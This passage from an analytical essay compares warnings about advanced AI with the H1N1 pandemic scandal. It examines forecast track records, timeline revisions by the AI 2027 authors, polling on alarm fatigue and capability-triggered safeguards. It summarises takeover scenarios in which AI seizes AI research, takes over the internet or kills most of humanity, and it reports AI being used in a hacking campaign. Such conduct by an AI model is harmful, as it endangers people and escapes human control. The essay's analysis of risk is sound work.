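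Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously while making their evidence and qualifications public. The suspicion that WHO's secret Emergency Committee attracted is a reason for caution. A workable system would need someone trusted to check the anonymous experts' financial interests. Anonymity would also do little to help a director-general or a health minister, who has to decide in public.

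### An agency that guards its credibility

Officials might hold back a warning to protect their credibility, even if they had no fear of blame. WHO can't force governments to act, so it depends on them believing its warnings. If a warning about a doubtful threat makes governments trust it less, they may not believe a later warning about a serious one.

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, put this dilemma into a mathematical model. An agency faces one threat after another, and each round works like this:

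1. The agency privately receives early information about a possible disaster. The information may or may not be accurate.
2. It decides what to announce, knowing that it might do better to make the threat sound larger or smaller than its information suggests.
3. A government, or anyone else who depends on the agency's information, decides whether to prepare.
4. The disaster happens or it doesn't, and the government revises its opinion of how accurate the agency's information is. This opinion is the agency's reputation, and it affects how the government responds in the next round.

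In the model, the agency's best strategy depends on its reputation. If its reputation is moderate, it should disclose everything it knows. If its reputation is high, it sometimes exaggerates threats, and it does so more as its reputation gets worse. If its reputation is low, it downplays threats, and it does so more as its reputation improves, until its reputation becomes moderate.

The agency in the model downplays the danger so that governments will listen to its later warnings, and it may keep quiet for the sake of the people those warnings could save. From outside, this looks like a chilling effect, though the agency is not acting out of fear of blame. The model also connects listeners' distrust to the agency's reluctance to warn, because the agency would have no reason to distort its message if listeners did not hold past errors against it.

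A model like this can show that an agency has a reason to hold back, but not that any real agency did so. In *COVID-19*, a March 2020 interview, Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang applied their ideas to WHO. They thought its reputation had suffered twice, first because critics accused it of exaggerating H1N1, and then because it declared the Ebola emergency too late. The headline was about why WHO "was afraid of crying 'pandemic'", but most of what they said about early 2020 concerned politics. They pointed out that WHO needed China to share information, that China was one of its main funders, and that the director-general's home country, Ethiopia, had close economic ties with China.

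Their explanation would be easier to test if someone had measured WHO's reputation with governments before each decision. Without that, it is too easy to fit the model to events afterwards. We can explain a late warning by saying WHO's reputation was low, and a false alarm by saying it was high.

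## Have warnings about imminent advanced AI failed so far?

How much less people should trust those who warn about advanced AI depends partly on how often the warnings have been wrong. Wrong warnings are hard to count because the warnings differ in kind. Some give a date by which AI will be able to do something, and these can be checked once the date passes. Some predict a specific harm, such as mass unemployment. If the harm hasn't happened, the prediction may be wrong, or the harm may not be due yet. Others say only that a catastrophe has some probability, which many uneventful years would not disprove.

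### Most forecasters expected slower progress

Predictions of when AI will gain particular capabilities are the easiest to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies made predictions that were mostly too early, though not by much. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

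| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
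| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expected a FrontierMath score of only 75% by 2030.

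Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and he argues for preparing for advanced AI, so a record of underestimates helps his case. But he also counted his own mistakes, and other researchers had found the same pattern earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that forecasters in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity underestimated AI's scores on several tests, and that superforecasters underestimated them the most.

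The record for 2025 alone is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the typical forecast for test scores was mostly close, and sometimes too high. Respondents expected AI to solve 88% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of that year, but the best system solved 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. The largest underestimates are therefore for 2026, especially in mathematics.

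### The problem that was supposed to last until 2054

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would reach future milestones. Their median estimate for solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) puts the effort at up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. The Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, followed in November. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the old problems that mathematicians have now settled with substantial help from AI. The median researcher's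 forecast was off by 28 years.

A different panel had come closer in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. But according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

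Another weakness of surveys of AI researchers is that the answers depend heavily on the wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. The two achievements are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

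### Dates that passed

Some well-known forecasts were clearly too early:

- Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do" within twenty years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists this with several similar forecasts from the period. No machine of 1985 came close.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and there is a shortage.
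- Elon Musk expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" in April 2024, as Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reports. In the same interview he also said "within two years", according to BusinessLIVE (2024). Both deadlines have passed. By the end of 2025 he was talking about 2026, a delay that Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) pointed out in its headline. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work.

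*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks twelve famous predictions. By August 2026 it had graded five of them, one as a success and four as misses. The success was AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of the misses was a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025. That verdict is debatable, because many programmers were paying for coding agents by that autumn.

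Lists of failed predictions are a poor measure of whether people exaggerate. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 44 failed forecasts by 30 people, going back to 1950. A forecast can miss its deadline only if it predicted something too early, so the list leaves out everyone who predicted it too late. The researchers who said 2054 made a larger error than Musk did, but they had set no deadline that people could watch.

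The Ledger is also slightly unfair to Hinton. He predicted how well AI would read scans, while the Ledger checked whether radiologists still had jobs. But he had also told people to stop training radiologists, and a country that followed this advice would have made its radiologist shortage worse.

### Late is not always wrong

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The Ledger counts this as a miss, since the deadline passed in September 2025. But Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code its staff and systems contributed that September. At Anthropic, then, the prediction came true at most a year late, which fits Todd's rule about company leaders well. If Amodei meant all the code in the world, the prediction may still be unfulfilled.

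Whether an error of a year matters depends on what someone was preparing. Amodei's forecast in March 2025 would have been useful, despite the wrong date, to a student choosing a career or a government drafting a law that takes three years to pass. A wrong date does more damage when preparations expire, as France's masks did. Some forecasts were too far off to be useful for planning. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997.

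Amodei's largest prediction is not due yet. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as expecting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic has also forecast very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected that forecast to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027, but criticized Anthropic for never making its confidence clear. Wording such as "we expect" suggests better than even odds. If Anthropic meant lower odds, a miss would count much less against it.

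### Why one group moved its date away from 2027 and back

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has documented its changes of mind unusually well. In April 2025 its members published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario they described as their best guess about the next few years. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people.

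*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the single most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, but did not claim that it would probably arrive by then. The median, the date with even odds of arrival before or after it, was later because the possible dates stretched far into the future. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

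| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the group moved its forecast dates later, newspapers treated the change as a retreat. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The group admitted that it had not given its medians much prominence. The title *AI 2027* also predictably led readers to remember that year.

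Measurable progress was also slower than forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that it ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025. Revenue grew slightly faster than they had predicted, but scores on software-fixing tests rose much more slowly than predicted.

Their forecasts then began to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median at November 2027 and progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that the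 Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The biggest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

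METR's estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and if the truth is near the bottom of that range, much of the reason for the revision disappears. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, and the forecasters could not say with confidence where the model had gone wrong. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but shifts of several years within eighteen months are a reason to give little weight to any particular year.

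Other careful forecasters expect advanced AI much later. In spring 2026, a panel forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median superforecaster's answer was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That date may be too late, because the panel expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks at the end of 2026 and it did so in April. Nobody can call the central prediction of *AI 2027* a miss for another year.

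### Which predicted harms have appeared?

A forecast that AI will cause harm depends on more conditions than a forecast of what AI will be able to do. AI has to be capable of the damage, someone has to use it that way or lose control of it, and defences have to fail.

Some predicted harms, such as radiologists losing their jobs, have not happened. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released the model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Others had built similar models by then, so the delay probably does not explain why so little went wrong.

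Other predicted harms have partly occurred. Researchers had long warned that AI would help hackers, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The hackers got into only a few of them. This did real harm, but far less than would be done by the attacks on power grids that people also warn about.

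The prediction that AI would displace human experts has also partly come true in mathematics. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research immediately after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tsimerman was worried about AI's dangers and saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. But mathematicians have not lost their jobs in large numbers, and Todd finds no large effect of AI on employment or economic output so far. Most forecasters had expected no large effect by now.

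The most serious predictions have not reached their deadlines. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, which means by 2030. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI kills most of humanity, also in 2030. Neither event has happened as of 2026, but that is not evidence that the forecasters were wrong about 2030, though a gradual loss of office jobs should become visible well before then.

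### Why one quiet year cannot refute a 10% risk

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in a post that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports other researchers' warnings from the same week.

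Suppose the risk is 10% over ten years and the same each year. The risk in any one year is then about 1%, because a 99% chance of escaping harm each year leaves about a 90% chance of escaping it for all ten. Someone who believes the 10% figure is about 99% sure that the first year will be quiet, while someone who sees no danger is 100% sure. A quiet first year therefore fits both views almost equally well, and the first person should still see a risk of about 9% over the remaining nine years.

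In practice, a quiet year is even weaker evidence than that, because people who fear extinction mostly fear systems more capable than today's and so expect most of the risk to come later in the decade. Even ten quiet years would be a single miss for a 10% forecast, which should reduce trust in the forecaster only slightly.

Some warnings are even harder to test. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives no date for that figure, so no number of years without a catastrophe would prove it wrong. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no date or probability, so it cannot have failed as a forecast.

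A forecast isn't more credible because it can't be refuted quickly. Shendruk objects that no data support these percentages, and she is right that nobody has measured them. In 2009, health officials could look back at three earlier flu pandemics, one of them catastrophic. AI catastrophes have no such precedents, so experts' estimates differ. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave a lower chance.

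People who expected rapid progress have earned some trust about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Their record helps only a little in judging whether it would kill anyone, because that depends mostly on how well people can control it. Gowers had not settled on a figure for the risk when he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new AI safety institute. He joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high.

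Readers can also change a deadline without noticing. Hubinger's warning covers the decade ending in September 2036, but Shendruk restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. Anyone who remembers her version will think the deadline has passed six years before it does.

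## Could failed AI warnings discredit preparation as H1N1 did?

If advanced AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, many people will probably say that forecasters raised a false alarm, whatever odds they gave. Governments might then find it easier to neglect AI safety, much as the H1N1 scandal probably made it easier for French officials to neglect their mask stockpile. How likely this is depends partly on whether AI warnings share the features that turned a mild pandemic into a scandal.

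### Why a backlash is plausible

Some people who take the danger seriously have worried about a backlash since 2023, when hundreds of researchers signed the statement on extinction and political leaders promised to look into the risk. Suppose AI that could threaten humanity is twenty years away. In the meantime, people would mostly see useful products, along with familiar harms such as fraud and biased software. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly. The public would have alarm fatigue, and politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would hesitate to do so again, even as the danger was getting closer.

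One reply is that AI would keep improving during those twenty years, so few people would look back on the warnings as foolish. That seems right so far. But people can also become less worried about impressive AI if they use it every day and nothing terrible happens.

Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the loudest warnings exaggerated what today's AI can do. He fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He also thinks the exaggeration has already done damage by bringing AI companies investment and persuading the US government that their products were vital to the nation's survival. In his account, officials believed the claims about AI's power and decided to seize that power instead of slowing AI down. Part of this argument now looks weaker, because AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Marcus himself dismissed as fantasy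 a forecast about famous mathematics problems, and the forecast came true in 2026.

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that today's forecasters hedge so much that failed warnings can't discredit them. Mueller, a political scientist, recalls that his colleague Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was heading unavoidably for nuclear war. Because Morgenthau had been so certain, he lost credibility as the years passed. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can say in 2036, if humanity survives, that they were "90 percent right".

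Mueller is correct that one quiet decade can hardly refute a single 10% forecast. But a forecaster who gave 10% to many separate dangers could be shown to be inaccurate, because if the forecasts were accurate, 22 such dangers would all pass without a disaster only about 10% of the time. Extinction forecasts are different because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Anyone who checks an old prediction of human extinction will find that it was wrong or is not yet due, so these forecasters have to earn trust on other questions.

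Mueller also expects that hardly anyone will notice if humanity is still here in ten years. If he is right, there would be no backlash. He agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but people usually need a warning before they decide.

Other people's failed warnings already count against AI researchers. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of mistaken panics and cites a 1964 magazine article that announced an age of famine. A bad forecast about food, made by different people using different methods, tells us very little about AI. It would be more telling if experts had often predicted that new technologies would end humanity, but they rarely did. Victorian doctors feared that railway travel could drive passengers mad. In 2008 a man sued to stop the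 Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it was safe. With AI, some of the field's leading researchers are themselves giving the warnings.

### A good lookout raises many false alarms

The boy in the fable lied about the wolf, but people now say "crying wolf" about anyone whose warning did not come true, which is unfair to honest lookouts. A shepherd with a valuable flock should accept many false alarms for every real wolf, for the same reason that a low action threshold justifies preparing for an unlikely pandemic. If villagers mock the lookout after his first mistake, he will learn to wait until the wolf is in plain sight before he warns them.

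His neighbours have less to lose, so they would sensibly stop coming long before he stopped shouting. Human extinction would be as bad for a government minister as for an AI researcher, so the two would disagree mainly about how likely it is and how much the precautions cost. But a minister who thinks the risk is small could still stop listening to an honest researcher, much as the neighbours stop coming.

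Good preparation can also make a sound warning look false. Many computer programs once stored years as two digits and could have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years fixing them, 2000 arrived with few serious failures, and people still cite the "Y2K" scare as an overreaction. Warnings about AI could look false in the same way if a company contains a dangerous system before it does harm.

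Few prominent researchers appear to have predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has already passed. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, but it gave no date for a disaster. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, so his estimate can't be shown to be wrong until 2043.

Proposing a safety rule is different from predicting disaster without it, though critics sometimes treat the two as the same. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict rules for AI models whose training took at least 10^23 computing operations. Meta had already let anyone download a model above that limit. The limit now looks far too low, and mistakes like this damage credibility even when they aren't failed predictions.

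This defence cannot last forever. If nobody has built AI capable of threatening humanity by the late 2030s, people will be right to place much less trust in those who expected it within ten years.

The events of September 2026 suggest that a warning doesn't need to sound certain to get attention. Hubinger's post put the chance of extinction at only "more than 10%", and it had 37 million views, according to *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Some campaigners think careful language is a mistake, because politicians respond to urgency and will ignore a warning full of caveats. The number of views doesn't show whether a cautious warning can lead to laws.

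### What AI shares with the H1N1 scandal

The scandal of 2010 had several causes, and AI warnings share some of them.

| Cause of the H1N1 scandal | In 2009–10 | AI warnings in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible public spending | Governments bought huge amounts of vaccine that few people used | Governments have spent little on preparing for advanced AI |
| Experts with a commercial stake | Drug companies had paid some of WHO's advisers | Many prominent warnings come from people who work for AI companies or used to |
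| Shifting definitions | WHO reworded its description of a pandemic without explanation | Forecasters mean different things by AGI |
| An official body that would not admit error | WHO refused to call the pandemic mild | No body has WHO's authority over AI |

Loose definitions could cause trouble. If a company announced that it had built AGI, critics could reply that it had merely lowered the standard, as critics accused WHO of doing with the word "pandemic". Forecasters could avoid much of this by choosing a specific task and saying in advance how they will check whether AI can do it.

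WHO could damage trust in pandemic warnings almost single-handedly because it was the organisation that declared pandemics. Nobody has that role for AI, so one researcher's mistake need not discredit the others. It also means that nobody can withdraw a failed warning on everyone's behalf, and critics can still blame the whole movement for its most careless members. The AI Futures Project has handled its errors better than WHO did in 2010, by grading its own predictions and explaining why it had changed its dates.

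### Jacob Coxon and the sales-pitch charge

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that he said neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger supported him in a post, and days later Amodei published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing the most advanced AI.

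Coxon insisted that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". Several critics suspected that it was, or at least that it worked like one:

- Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still be good advertising. If AI could wipe out civilisation, customers will assume it can handle their emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.
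- Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best, and so let the industry decide what the debate was about.
- Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, writes on a campaign group's website that people can no longer tell whether a new warning means a catastrophe or a share sale. He adds that when AI companies ask for regulation, people start to suspect them of wanting to raise their rivals' costs.

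This is close to what Wodarg said about vaccine makers in 2009, and it has the same weakness, because an AI company's interest in looking powerful does not prove that it invented the danger. The incentives are also less simple than in 2009. A vaccine maker gained when governments believed the warning and ordered vaccine. An AI company might attract investors by frightening people, but a government that believes the warning might restrict what the company sells. Coxon had also given up his job, though former employees of AI companies often keep shares.

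Marcus thinks Coxon is a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because Coxon worked there for about three years. He sees less reason to trust those employees' judgment on whether AI could kill everyone. Marcus is convinced many of them are sincere, and he objects to false claims about Coxon's career and politics, but he thinks a decade of such warnings has mainly made AI companies richer.

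These critics differ from WHO's critics in what they want governments to do. Flynn thought governments had done too much. Jones says there is a very real risk that AI will help people build biological weapons or attack power and water systems, and he wants regulation. Marcus says society should work much harder on AI safety. If critics like Jones and Marcus persuade governments, those governments might ignore forecasts of extinction and still regulate AI more strictly.

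### Cheap precautions and late arrivals

Britain spent about £1.2 billion on swine flu. In 2023 it promised an initial £100 million for the team that became its AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded government bodies that test advanced AI. AI preparation has no equivalent of a stockpile of expired vaccine, so a parliamentary inquiry would have much less to criticise.

That would change if governments adopted expensive precautions. A long pause in AI development could cost far more than the H1N1 vaccine did, by delaying medicines and slowing economic growth. If the pause ended and nobody could point to a disaster it had prevented, its opponents would have a strong grievance. President Trump already opposes slowing down because he thinks it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

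People can also see AI improving. By the summer of 2009 it was clear that most people with H1N1 recovered, so everyday experience made the warnings look exaggerated. With AI, what people see mostly supports the forecasters who expected rapid progress, though it is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

The most important difference is that AI could arrive late and still be harmful. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then.

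| Result at the end of 2027 | Chance | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI has not arrived | 50% | The date may have been too early |
| It has arrived without a catastrophe | 45% | The danger may have been exaggerated |
| It has arrived and caused a catastrophe | 5% | The warning was justified |

A listener who remembers only "catastrophe by 2027" will count the first two results as failures, so the forecaster has a 95% chance of seeming to have raised a false alarm. Only the second result resembles H1N1, in which the feared event happened and proved mild. In the first, the danger is still ahead, and governments have gained time to prepare for it.

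### Are people tired of the warnings yet?

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, said people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. American surveys since then mostly suggest the opposite.

The best evidence is a poll question asked in both 2023 and 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Three years of warnings without a catastrophe therefore did not make either group noticeably less worried.

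This doesn't rule out fatigue. AI became much more capable during those years, and more insiders spoke out, so concern might have risen further if people had not heard similar warnings before. Political differences also suggest that a failed forecast could discredit the warnings more with one party than the other. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

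Other polls from autumn 2026 found widespread worry. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September by AP-NORC, a polling centre. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results from the same month:

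| What Americans said | Share |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% |
| Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% |
| Companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 30% |
| Companies should slow down | 47% |

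According to Sandman and Lanard, people who stopped trusting WHO in 2010 also began to doubt the danger. Most Americans, however, seem to both distrust AI companies and fear AI. That makes sense if they think a careless company is more likely to build something dangerous. People who suspect that the companies' warnings are a sales pitch may therefore still want the companies to be regulated.

AP-NORC's interviews took place less than three weeks after Coxon resigned, so some of this worry may fade as news coverage does. But Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one.

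Americans are unusual, though. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. People can like AI and still fear a catastrophe, but American polls are a poor guide to how Europeans, who were angriest about H1N1, would react to a failed AI warning.

It is also easy to tell a pollster that you support precautions. After H1N1, far more Australians said they would get vaccinated in a future pandemic than had taken the H1N1 vaccine. Politicians' actions are therefore a better test of fatigue than polls.

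So far, some politicians have become more willing to act. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024 but signed a narrower one a year later. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Trump's resistance is a serious obstacle, but he cites China as his reason, not earlier false alarms.

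### The test in 2027

Anthropic's forecast of very powerful AI and the latest one from the AI Futures Project are both for 2027. Franzen also quotes Amodei, who wrote in a September essay that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027. Amodei was describing something AI might become able to do, but if nothing happens, many people will remember it as a failed prediction.

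A missed forecast should reduce trust in the forecasters' dates, though by less than many people will assume. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some milestone arrives before 2028, and a listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The true chance is 50% if the forecaster is reliable, but only 10% if not. The listener's confidence in the forecaster should rise from 50% to about 83% if the milestone arrives, and fall to about 36% if it doesn't.

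Readers may also forget which event a date was predicted for. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the passage of *AI 2027* in which AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. He then reports that Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, has put the risk of extinction at one in five and at one in three. Immediately afterwards, Pinker says that the authors' most likely year was 2027, then six weeks away. He does add that their medians were later, but he does not say that the year was for the arrival of advanced AI. A reader could easily expect the world to end in 2027 and conclude in January 2028 that Alexander had been wrong about extinction.

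Pollsters could test for alarm fatigue by repeating the 2023 question in 2028. If concern had fallen sharply while AI was still improving and advanced AI had not arrived, fatigue would be a likely explanation. If advanced AI had arrived and done no harm, people would have a good reason to worry less.

### Making a warning easier to trust after a miss

The easiest remedy is to state a probability. Listeners can then judge how much weight to give a warning that doesn't come true, and Caviola and colleagues found that they tend to blame the warner less. The number is less convincing if nobody explains where it came from, which is why Jones mocks the round figures of 10%, 20% and 30%. A forecaster could list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe and estimate the chance of each, so that critics could dispute a particular step.

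Forecasters should also separate when advanced AI might arrive from how dangerous it might be. For example, they could give a 50% chance that it arrives by 2027 and add that a later arrival would not by itself make it safer. They should say this before the date passes, because afterwards it will sound like an excuse.

Published track records from both sceptics and people who give warnings would help the public decide whose predicted dates to trust, but not whose fears of extinction to believe.

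WHO learned in 2010 that hiding advisers' financial interests makes people suspicious. People who warn about AI could say whether they own shares in an AI company or depend on donors who fund safety research. Disclosure alone would not show how these interests affect a warning, because a shareholder could have reasons both to exaggerate AI's power and to play down its dangers. But it would stop critics from claiming to have uncovered them.

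The most promising remedy is to decide in advance which AI capabilities would trigger a precaution. Anthropic's policy, for example, required stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tests had not shown that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out, which it had done for earlier models. It therefore released the model in May 2025 with stronger protection against theft and filters to block dangerous answers.

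Anthropic's filters can work without anyone predicting the year the danger will arrive. If the danger turns out to be smaller than Anthropic feared, the company can relax the filters, and most users will have lost little because the filters cover a narrow range of topics. France, by contrast, had to pay for millions of unused vaccine doses.

A rule like this still needs the right trigger. WHO's pandemic phases also depended on something officials could observe, but they left out severity. A limit on computing power can fail in the same way, because it measures the size of a training run instead of what the model can do. Anthropic also wrote its own rule and judged its own model, an obvious conflict of interest that critics can point to. Independent safety standards, which most Americans support, would reduce that problem.

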